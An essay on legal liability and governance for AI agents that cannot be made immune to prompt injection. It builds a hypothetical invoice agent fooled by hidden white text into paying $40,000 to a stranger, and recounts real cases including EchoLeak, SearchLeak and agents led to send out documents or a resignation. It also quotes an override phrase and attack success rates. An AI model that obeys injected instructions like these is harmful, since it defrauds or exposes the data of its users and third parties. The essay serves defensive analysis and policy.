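# Governing AI agents whose exposure to prompt injection cannot be eliminated

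## What prompt injection is and why it raises a legal problem

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, buying goods, deleting files or running code. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that the agent will read, to make it serve the attacker instead of its user. Security agencies and the companies that build agents say that this weakness may never go away entirely, yet firms sell agents and use them in offices and browsers. Regulators, courts and insurers therefore have to decide how to treat a product with a dangerous flaw that its makers know about and cannot remove.

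The attack can be direct or indirect. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attack techniques, divides a model's input into standing instructions from the application, a message from the user, and data such as web pages, emails and files. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the message. In indirect injection, a third party plants it in the data, and the user may have done nothing wrong. For agents, the indirect form is the main concern and the usual meaning of "prompt injection". The US standards institute NIST calls it "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). It differs from a jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to ignore its safety training.

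### The invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Each day the agent reads the new emails and invoices in the accounts inbox, checks them against orders and pays what is due from the company's bank account. A stranger then emails a PDF invoice that looks to a human like a routine bill for printer paper. In white text on a white background, the stranger has added that the company's largest supplier has changed banks, and that the $40,000 due to it today should go to a new account. The agent reads the hidden text along with the rest and sends the $40,000 to the stranger. Nobody has broken into the network, stolen a password or clicked on a malicious link, and the payment log records an authorised agent paying an expected sum on the expected day.

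Government agencies already plan for a similar attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, includes a scenario about a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The intruder gets in by a different route from the invoice, but again does damage through powers that the company itself gave the agent.

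### Why SQL injection had a cure

Prompt injection is a vulnerability class, a type of weakness that many systems share, rather than a single bug that a patch can fix. Engineers have eliminated some earlier vulnerability classes. Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database.

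A web page might let suppliers look up their own invoices. The supplier types its name, and the program pastes the name into a command: `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Acme'`. The database uses the quotation marks to tell where the name begins and ends. Suppose an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. The command now requests every invoice where the supplier is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker gets the whole table.

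*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remedy was the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's input arrives. Better filters for suspicious names had not solved the problem. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the database a command with an empty slot: `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`. The database parses it, which settles what is command and what is data. The program then supplies the name. Because the parsing is already done, nothing an attacker types, including quotation marks, can become a command. The database only compares the input with the supplier names on file.

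A language model has no such slot. The application's instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoice all go in as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the model repeatedly predicts the next token. English has no grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, as SQL does, so "send the payment to this account" is the same string of words in a manager's request and in a stranger's PDF. Developers can put tags around the invoice to mark it as data, and they can train the model to give text inside the tags no authority. Both measures make attacks harder, but the tags are only more tokens, and training only makes the model likely to disregard instructions inside them, whereas a database's parser enforces the separation every time.

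Developers also cannot have the model disregard the contents of documents. The invoice agent, for example, has to take the amount and account number from the invoice to do its job. Damianakis and Psounis trace both the usefulness of language models and their weakness to one design choice, which lets any text in the input influence the next action. Blocking known attacks also offers little protection. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>250</sup> possible texts of fifty tokens, and a filter that catches "ignore previous instructions" will miss most rewordings of that request.

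### What the NCSC and OpenAI conceded

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) addresses security professionals who assumed that both could be fixed in the same way. Its author is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research; the NCSC withholds most of its staff's surnames. He suggests viewing the problem as one of a confused deputy, a program that mistakenly lets someone with less authority use its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nothing inside it separates the words it should act on from the words it should only read.

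He concluded that organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after their chosen safeguards are in place. They should make attacks less likely, limit what a successful one can do, and keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He wrote that there was "a good chance" that no cure will come, but did not claim to have proved one impossible. The history of SQL injection still worried him. Although that flaw had a known remedy, attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and before most had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* (2025) names Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the organisations that suffered breaches.

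Two weeks later OpenAI said much the same about Atlas, its web browser in which an agent can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likens it to scams and social engineering. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to search for weaknesses in Atlas. In one attack it found, an email sat in a test inbox until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks, and it expects repeated rounds of this work to reduce the risk materially. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido, was less hopeful, telling Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like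 ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing catches obvious failures but does not change the underlying dynamic.

The two concessions rest on different grounds. David C's argument is about how current models are built, and it would no longer apply if someone built a model with a real boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI's comparison with scams is about adversaries. Fraudsters deceive even people who know the difference between an order from their boss and a letter from a stranger, so a boundary alone might not be enough.

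Research published since then has mostly strengthened the first argument. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation between them. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that resistance will require fundamental advances in AI science. By October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis were describing broad agreement in the field that the problem can be contained but not, in practice, solved. Test results support this view. In a public contest that NIST describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked each of the 13 advanced models at least once. The claim that nobody can eliminate the exposure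 is therefore well supported for models of the current design, but it does not establish how small the exposure can become.

### EchoLeak

The weakness has appeared in widely used products. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that a single email could extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads it while scanning the inbox in the background, follows the instructions and gathers sensitive material from the user's files, which can include emails, spreadsheets and chats. It then hides the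 source of the instructions so that the user cannot trace what happened. The user does not have to click on anything for the attack to work.

There is no sign that the flaw harmed anyone. Microsoft told Goldman that it had affected no customers. In a June 2025 assessment included in GCVE's record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US cyber security agency listed known exploitation as "none", though it rated the possible technical impact as "total". The repair took about five months, which Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers did not have to install anything, but they also had no way to repair Copilot themselves while they waited.

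The patch blocked one route but left Copilot open to other attacks of the same kind. Gruss attributed the basic fault to agents using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and he expected other vendors' agents to have it too. A year later, researchers at another firm, Varonis, got data out of Copilot again. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) describes their attack, SearchLeak, which began with instructions inside a web address on a genuine Microsoft domain and could reach emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft fixed that flaw as well and reported no evidence of misuse. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists another Copilot flaw of this type, which Microsoft patched in August 2026.

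Researchers found both EchoLeak and SearchLeak before any known criminal use, so there was no loss for a court or an insurer to allocate. In the invoice case, a criminal exploits the flaw before researchers find it, so there is a loss to allocate.

### Who might pay

Six parties can figure in such a loss, and each controls something different.

| Party | In the invoice case | What that party controls |
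|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The stranger who sent the PDF | The hidden text |
| Developer | The firm that trained the language model | How well the model resists injected instructions |
| Product maker | The firm that built a payments agent on the model and sold it | Filters, default permissions, requests for confirmation |
| Deployer | The company that put the agent to work | Which accounts and files the agent can reach |
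| User | The employee who told the agent to clear the day's invoices | The wording of the task, and any approvals the product asks for |
| Outside victim | The supplier still waiting for $40,000 | Nothing |

One firm may hold several of these positions. OpenAI is both developer and product maker for Atlas, and a company that builds its own agent on a rented model is both product maker and deployer. Who bears the loss can also vary. A company that pays a thief will usually still owe its supplier, so the company pays twice and the supplier suffers only delay. If the attacker had instead used the hidden text to obtain the supplier's confidential price list, the supplier would have suffered a loss that a second payment could not repair.

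The attacker is legally liable for the loss, since fraud is a crime and a ground for a civil claim almost everywhere, but the money is often hard to recover. A person who can send an invoice from anywhere will tend to use a false name and an account in a country where the victim's courts have little reach, and can move the money on before anybody notices. Hijacked agents slow detection further. In the procurement scenario, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that audit logs look legitimate when an intruder acts through a trusted agent. A judgment recovers nothing if the victim cannot find the attacker or the attacker has nothing left to seize. So in most cases the question is how to divide the loss among parties who did not intend it. Their separate contributions may also be hard to establish. The same agencies warn that when several agents share the planning, retrieval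 and execution of a payment, fragmented logs can obscure which component or design choice led to the error.

Lawyers have a few basic tools for dividing a loss of this kind. Negligence is the breach of a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The supplier or the company would have to show, for example, that the product maker left out a safeguard that a sensible firm would have included, and that the omission caused the loss. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but in a claim over a product the victim must ordinarily still show that a defect caused the loss. Failure to warn is a narrower claim that the seller knew or should have known of a danger buyers would not see for themselves, and did not tell them. Insurance works alongside these rules and comes in two kinds, and a firm can have one without the other. First-party cover reimburses a policyholder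 for its own loss, such as the company's missing $40,000. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others, such as the sum a court orders the product maker to pay the company.

None of these tools fits prompt injection neatly, because firms foresee the harm but cannot fully prevent it. There are five competing responses. Under a disclosure rule, sellers would state the risk plainly and customers would decide whether an agent is worth it. A duty of care would make firms pay for hijackings only if they had neglected reasonable safeguards. Liability without fault would make the firms that supply or run agents pay however careful they had been. Insurers could push firms towards safer agents by refusing cover or pricing it according to the safeguards in place. Finally, the law could forbid agents to do certain things, such as paying an unfamiliar account without a person's approval,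 even if the buyer and seller were willing to accept the risk.

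## The case for disclosure and informed choice

The lightest of the five responses would let firms sell agents much as they do now, provided they tell buyers about the risk. The first argument for it is that buyers face very different risks. A market researcher might use an agent that reads public web pages and writes summaries, with no access to email or money. If hidden text hijacks it, she gets a bad summary. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account can lose $40,000 in a morning. A single safety standard would either deprive the researcher of a cheap tool that suits her or fail to protect the company. Buyers also know things that sellers do not, such as which accounts the agent will reach and who checks the payments. If they are told how often attacks succeed, they can weigh that risk against the hours saved.

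In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) defends this kind of choice for products in general. He argues that interests such as personal autonomy and consumer choice may sometimes outweigh safety, and he wants buyers to have access to products that are cheaper but less safe. Disclosure is also practical, because no official has to decide how much risk is too much and firms can start at once. Published figures may also lead developers to compete on safety. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published attack rates for its browser agent, saying it wanted to help customers make informed decisions and encourage the rest of the industry to invest in defences.

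### Comment k

American law already accepts a version of this argument for drugs. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, makes sellers strictly liable for defective products. A Restatement binds only the courts that adopt it, but many have adopted this section. Comment k to the section makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example, reproduced in The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k*, is the Pasteur rabies vaccine. The vaccine not uncommonly did serious damage, but patients who went without it died of rabies, so selling it was justified.

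The exception applies only if the product is useful enough to justify a known risk and no one currently knows how to make it safe for its ordinary use. The seller must also prepare it properly and give a proper warning. An agent meets some of these conditions more easily than others.

Many agents are clearly useful, but the benefit has to justify the danger. A company without an invoice agent can pay a clerk instead, which is nothing like going without a rabies vaccine. The danger is easier to justify for an agent that lets a blind person use websites designed for sighted people.

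Nobody can eliminate prompt injection from models of the current design, so agents built on them seem to meet the requirement that nobody can make the product safe. But courts may also ask whether a safer design was feasible. According to a summary of Arkansas law on JD Supra, a seller there must show that no feasible alternative design would achieve the product's purpose at less risk. The comparison includes the size of the risk avoided and the costs and benefits of each design. An alternative invoice agent could use the same model, with added software that holds any payment to a changed bank account until an employee has telephoned the supplier. It would still pay most bills unattended, and the phone check could have prevented the $40,000 loss even if the flaw in the model is unavoidable.

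A vaccine is properly prepared, roughly, if the batch matches the formula and contains no contaminants. The equivalent for an agent would be running as designed with its safeguards on, which is harder to establish because the product can change from one request to the next. For example, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a safety test report that a developer publishes with a new model), Claude Fable 5.1 hands a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a filter detects possible hacking content. In one coding test, the older model produced 95% of the valid responses, and every successful attack came through it. A customer who had read only about Fable 5.1 would have known little about the model that produced most of those responses.

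The warning condition depends on who receives the warning. Comment k notes that many of the drugs it covers can legally reach patients only through a physician, who knows both the drug and the patient. A large company's security team can fill a similar role for the invoice agent, but a person who installs a browser agent at home has no such adviser.

The exception might do little for an agent's maker even if the agent met every condition. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, but the company has lost money, so it may have no claim under that section for comment k to defeat. *Unavoidably Unsafe (Comment k)* explains that in Colorado the comment is a defence to strict liability but not to a claim that the seller broke an express warranty, such as a written assurance that the agent resists hidden instructions. Hoffman (1993), in *Unavoidably Unsafe Products*, found that most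 of the products that had qualified were pharmaceuticals. Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, reviewed the American Law Institute's debate over section 402A and found comment k too ambiguous to settle whether strict liability should cover dangers inherent in a product's design. He argued that strict liability should cover them. Comment k is therefore a respectable precedent for the reasoning behind disclosure, but a doubtful defence for an agent maker in court.

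### Four kinds of disclosure

People who call for disclosure may mean warning users, giving buyers attack rates, reporting to authorities or telling investors about risks. Each has different legal consequences.

OpenAI gives users of its Atlas browser a typical warning. It advises them to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The post containing this advice gives no attack rate. In the United States, product liability law puts the duty to warn on sellers, and a seller that omits or understates a danger risks a failure-to-warn claim. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, also applies to misleading statements and omissions.

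Attack rates help buyers choose between products or decide what to connect an agent to. Developers publish them mostly by choice, but the figures still have to be true. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in tests on general text. A firm that invented a low attack rate would risk similar action, and business customers could sue it for misrepresentation or breach of warranty.

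Reports to authorities concern particular flaws and incidents. One example is the public catalogue entry for EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in 2025. EU law requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, while in the United States an entry in the catalogue is mostly voluntary. Knowingly making a false statement to a US federal agency is a crime. Timing matters more for these reports than for a general warning. If researchers had published the details of EchoLeak at the start of the five-month repair, criminals could have learned the attack while customers had no way to stop it.

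The remaining kind of disclosure is to investors. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, and Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require them to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They would probably not have to report a flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft says affected no customers. Investors can sue over misleading filings. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that omitted a privacy flaw the company already knew about in its Google+ social network. By the same reasoning, an agent maker may be misleading its shareholders if it writes that attackers "could" hijack its product when it knows they already have.

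### What the companies publish

Buyers can find much less safety information than the argument for informed choice assumes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, and gave each company four weeks to correct the entries. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. Companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Only seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection. The Index covers only public documents, so some firms may show more to large customers in private.

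Enterprise agents had the widest gaps, with information missing for 66% of the items, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Most product makers build on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those developers publish more. But a buyer cannot learn how the finished agent behaves from a report on the model, because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, the important behaviour also depends on the agent's tools, memory and planning. They found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

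Developers differ in what they disclose. In early 2026 VentureBeat compared what three of them had published about recent models. It used "surfaces" to mean the environments in which an agent works, such as a coding tool, a web browser or a whole desktop.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) | OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rates by surface | Published | Benchmark scores only | Improvement over earlier models only |
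| Effect of repeated attempts | Published, for 1 to 200 attempts | Not published | Not published |
| Results with safeguards on and off | Published | Not published | Not published |

Meta's best-known publication on the subject, the 2025 "Agents Rule of Two," is advice to developers on limiting an agent's powers, not a set of test results.

OpenAI has since devoted more space to prompt injection. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) spends about two pages on it, and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also covers it. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The lower score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' invoices. Anthropic has also continued to cover prompt injection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section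 on it in Anthropic's November card.

### What a usable attack figure must state

An attack rate means little without the conditions of the test. At a minimum, the publisher should name the product and surface, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use, and who did the testing, and should describe the attacker. Anthropic's September card shows how much the attacker matters. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 56.87% on the same scenarios when Gray Swan used a stronger attacker that had trained for longer on more varied attacks.

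The number of attempts matters because a real attacker can try again. When Anthropic turned on a safeguard that inspects incoming material, the weaker attacker's success rate fell to 2.05% of attempts, but it still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios at least once. A buyer could not have worked out one number from the other, because the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0205)<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%, and nearly every scenario would have been broken, rather than 45% of them. A company needs to know whether its own use resembles the weaker scenarios.

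Attack success rates can differ even more between surfaces. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt on a graphical desktop worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The safeguards in the test also have to match those in the product. Anthropic ran its own browser test of Claude Cowork with and without safeguards, and says the version without them does not exist in the product. Customers therefore need the rate with safeguards, though the rate without them is useful to researchers comparing models.

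Anthropic ran that browser test itself, using attacks originally developed against an older model. None succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. This is encouraging, but it does not show what an attacker who had studied Fable 5.1 could do. Outside testers make mistakes too. Gray Swan found that some results in earlier cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had used step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic published the correction.

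Published figures can also become outdated when a test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general test. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how it handled Anthropic's filters. Anyone comparing two vendors therefore has to check that both used the same version of the test.

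Even a reliable success rate is only part of what a buyer needs. The company's expected yearly loss is the success rate multiplied by the number of hostile invoices it receives and the average loss from each successful attack. With a 1% success rate, 50 hostile invoices a year and an average loss of $40,000, that comes to $20,000. The developer can measure the success rate and the company can estimate the average loss, but neither has a reliable way to know how many hostile invoices will arrive. That number could rise quickly if criminals learn that a popular agent can be tricked into paying.

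### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Research on older hazards suggests that people respond to information, and that how much they respond depends on what they can do about the hazard. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that the Chrome and Firefox browsers had collected on more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encryption certificates and 70% of Chrome's. The two browsers have different users, so design may not explain the whole difference, but users of both heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings.

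Unlike a general notice about prompt injection, those warnings appeared at the moment of danger, concerned one page and offered an easy way out. A notice that an agent "may follow hidden instructions" appears at installation and applies to everything the agent will read. Anthropic told users of Claude Cowork to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", replied that it was unfair to ask this of people who do not program. Days after Cowork's launch, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make Cowork send out a user's confidential documents without anyone's approval, so even an attentive user would have had no request to refuse. When agents do ask for approval, users may come to grant it out of habit.

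Breach-notification laws, which American states adopted at different times, require firms to tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different adoption dates to compare identity theft reports across states from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Victims who learned of a breach could watch their accounts, and firms had a new reason to avoid the embarrassment of having to report one. A similarly small effect for agents would leave most of the losses in place.

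Sellers' incentive to disclose risks depends partly on what buyers must prove in court. When a buyer sues over a missing warning, the court has to decide whether a proper warning would have prevented the injury. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, a commentary on a draft of the American Law Institute's later Restatement on products liability, reports that most courts at the time presumed that it would have. The draft instead required claimants to prove it. Under that rule, a company suing over an agent would have to show that, had it known the attack rate, it would have bought a different agent or kept this one away from its bank account. The commentary argues that without the presumption, sellers will have too little incentive to warn about unavoidable risks. A disclosure regime for agents would need a similar presumption, or a regulator who can penalise a failure to warn before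 it causes harm.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Informed choice protects the person who makes the choice. But the supplier in the invoice case did not buy the agent, read the warning or share in the savings, and may not know that its customer uses an agent. A defender of disclosure can answer that the company will usually still owe the supplier its money, so the company bears the loss and has good reason to choose carefully.

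That answer works for debts but not for secrets such as the supplier's price list, whose theft may do the company little harm. The supplier would need its own claim, for negligence or breach of a confidentiality agreement. Disclosure could help that claim, because a company that had read a published attack rate would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But the supplier would then be relying on liability law, and the company could not defend itself by saying it had consented to the risk.

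### A warning in place of a safer design

Even where the buyer is the only victim, current American doctrine limits what a warning can excuse. Under section 2 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement on products liability (1998), as quoted in an NYU Law course outline, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. Under comment l, which *Remove Child Before Washing* discusses, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and may not substitute a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

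The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in a case about a man who mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. He had seen a warning against doing so, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, his lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that its competitors had already adopted. The court held that the warning did not defeat the claim. Similarly, if rival payments agents hold payments to changed bank accounts until someone has checked them, a maker that leaves out the check cannot count on a warning in the manual to protect it.

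Supporters of disclosure can point to the older Restatement, which let a seller assume that buyers would read and heed a warning. Some scholars still prefer that approach because the newer one can reward people who ignore clear instructions and can override the wishes of those who understood the danger. For example, a firm that pays thousands of small, urgent bills might knowingly prefer an agent that never stops to ask. Under Comment l, adequate instructions and warnings will also normally be enough when no safer design is reasonably available. This rule suits the researcher's agent, which has no accounts to protect and little to redesign. It helps the maker of the payments agent much less, because that maker would have to persuade a court that it was unreasonable to build in a telephone call before paying a new account.

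## The case for a duty of reasonable care

A rule that a warning cannot replace a reasonable safeguard works only if there is a way to decide which safeguards are reasonable. Supporters of a duty of care would decide this by applying the ordinary negligence standard to every firm that supplies or runs an agent. It makes little sense to blame a firm for failing to build an agent that hidden text will never fool, because nobody can do that with current models. But any firm can decide whether its agent may pay an account it has never paid before, and a firm that skips a check whose benefits outweigh its burdens can fairly be held responsible.

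The duty also shifts attention from the model to how the company deployed it. Every agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, so vulnerability alone cannot distinguish a careful company from a reckless one. A court would look at which accounts the agent could reach, who confirmed changes of bank details, and whether the product maker had left that confirmation step off by default. Firms can change all of these before the next attack.

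Proving that the flaw cannot be fixed does not by itself free a firm from the duty, because the firm also chose to use the agent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence law cannot address AI failures that current science cannot predict or prevent, since a court can name no precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that a court can find the release itself careless if the remaining risk is too large. He cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case in which a woman hit by a cricket ball in the road lost because balls so rarely left the ground. Lord Reid added, however, that a club should not play at all on a ground where play creates a substantial risk. Similarly, it might be careless to let an agent that reads strangers' email move a pension fund's money unsupervised. Ramakrishnan also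 looked for AI developers that had defended a lawsuit by calling their model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, but found that they instead pleaded that they had taken reasonable precautions.

### The Hand formula

The best-known American test of a reasonable precaution comes from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless when

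B < P × L

P × L is the expected loss. A precaution rarely removes all of it, so the right comparison is between the precaution's cost and how much it reduces the expected loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hijacking would cost a large company and its suppliers $3 million, and that the chance of one in any year is 2%. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. If having an employee confirm payments cuts the chance to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $12,000, a saving of $48,000 a year. If confirmation costs $40,000 a year in staff time and delay, the company is negligent if it doesn't require it. The company may leave it out if it costs $80,000, or even $55,000, which is less than the original expected loss but more than the $48,000 saved.

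The calculation includes losses to outsiders, which a company deciding only for itself would ignore. Suppose $1 million of the $3 million loss would fall on the company and $2 million on suppliers whose confidential prices leaked. The confirmation would save the company 1.6% of $1 million, or $16,000, so the company would not spend $40,000 on it. Unlike disclosure, a duty of care makes the company also count the $32,000 saved for suppliers.

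A company that confirms its payments still has a 0.4% chance of a hijacking each year. If one happens, under the formula the victims cannot recover from the company in negligence.

Courts also have no reliable figure for P, since the number of attacks is unknown and criminals may learn to fool the employee who confirms the payments. Juries seldom do the arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. They can consider official guidance and what similar firms do, but common practice is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners did not supply radios. By that reasoning, an agent maker could not excuse a missing safeguard by showing that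 its competitors had also left it out.

### A safer design for the invoice agent

When a claim concerns the product rather than the conduct of the company using it, courts examine the design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the test changed. The American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement judged a product by what ordinary consumers would expect. Its 1998 successor required claimants to identify a reasonable alternative design that kept the product's benefits. According to Sharkey, this stricter test has not spread widely, but most courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in some form. A workable alternative is strong evidence of a defect under either approach.

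The company in the invoice case could propose a safer agent, though not an immune one. This agent would read the amount and invoice number from the PDF but take the bank account from a supplier list it cannot edit. Hidden text might still fool the model, but the $40,000 would go to the supplier's existing account. The company would have to show that the maker could have built this version when it sold the product, and that this version would have kept most of the time savings. The maker could answer that someone would have to update the list whenever a supplier actually changed banks. How burdensome safer designs are in practice is a matter for evidence.

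The alternative must also have prevented the loss that actually happened. If the hidden text had instead raised a $4,000 bill to $40,000, the locked supplier list would not have helped, because the agent would still have taken the amount from the PDF. The company would need a different design, such as one that compares each invoice with the original order.

A claim against the developer of the underlying model is harder. Sharkey argues that developers, like the makers of other parts, can be liable for a defective component. But if the model resisted hidden text as well as its rivals did, the company cannot cite a better one. Published attack rates would matter because they could show that a maker who chose a much weaker model to save a little money had an obvious alternative.

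### Whether an agent is a product

A design-defect claim requires a product, and American courts have often treated software as a service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction would help the invoice company, because its complaint is about a payment, not anything the agent wrote.

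*Garcia* is a weak precedent, however. The parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling. Product liability is mostly state law, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Several families have since brought similar suits against OpenAI. Sharkey wants courts to ask whether software exposes society to grave and widespread harm instead of whether it is tangible. Courts have begun to do this in some claims against social media platforms.

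A negligence claim does not require a product. If a court decided that the invoice agent was a service, the company could still argue that the agent's maker had been careless. The company would mainly lose the rules that let buyers prove a defect without proving what the maker did wrong.

### The attacker's crime

The maker would next argue that a thief caused the loss. Courts sometimes treat a later crime as the sole legal cause of harm, particularly when the defendant had little reason to expect it. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a federal appeals court dismissed claims against a fertiliser maker after bombers turned fertiliser into a weapon. The claimants could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

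The invoice case is different because payment checks exist to prevent fraud. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The maker would also struggle to call the attack unexpected after the NCSC and OpenAI had both publicly warned of it. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which Sharkey discusses, the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have to warn about asbestos in parts that others added later. That case concerned a warning, and a predictable parts supplier rather than a thief, but it shows that a manufacturer can still be responsible when someone else introduces the hazard.

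The crime may still reduce what the victim recovers. Some states let juries assign a share of the fault to an absent thief and make each defendant pay only its own share. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the thief and 30% on the maker, the victim would recover $12,000 on a $40,000 claim against the maker.

### Losses that are only money

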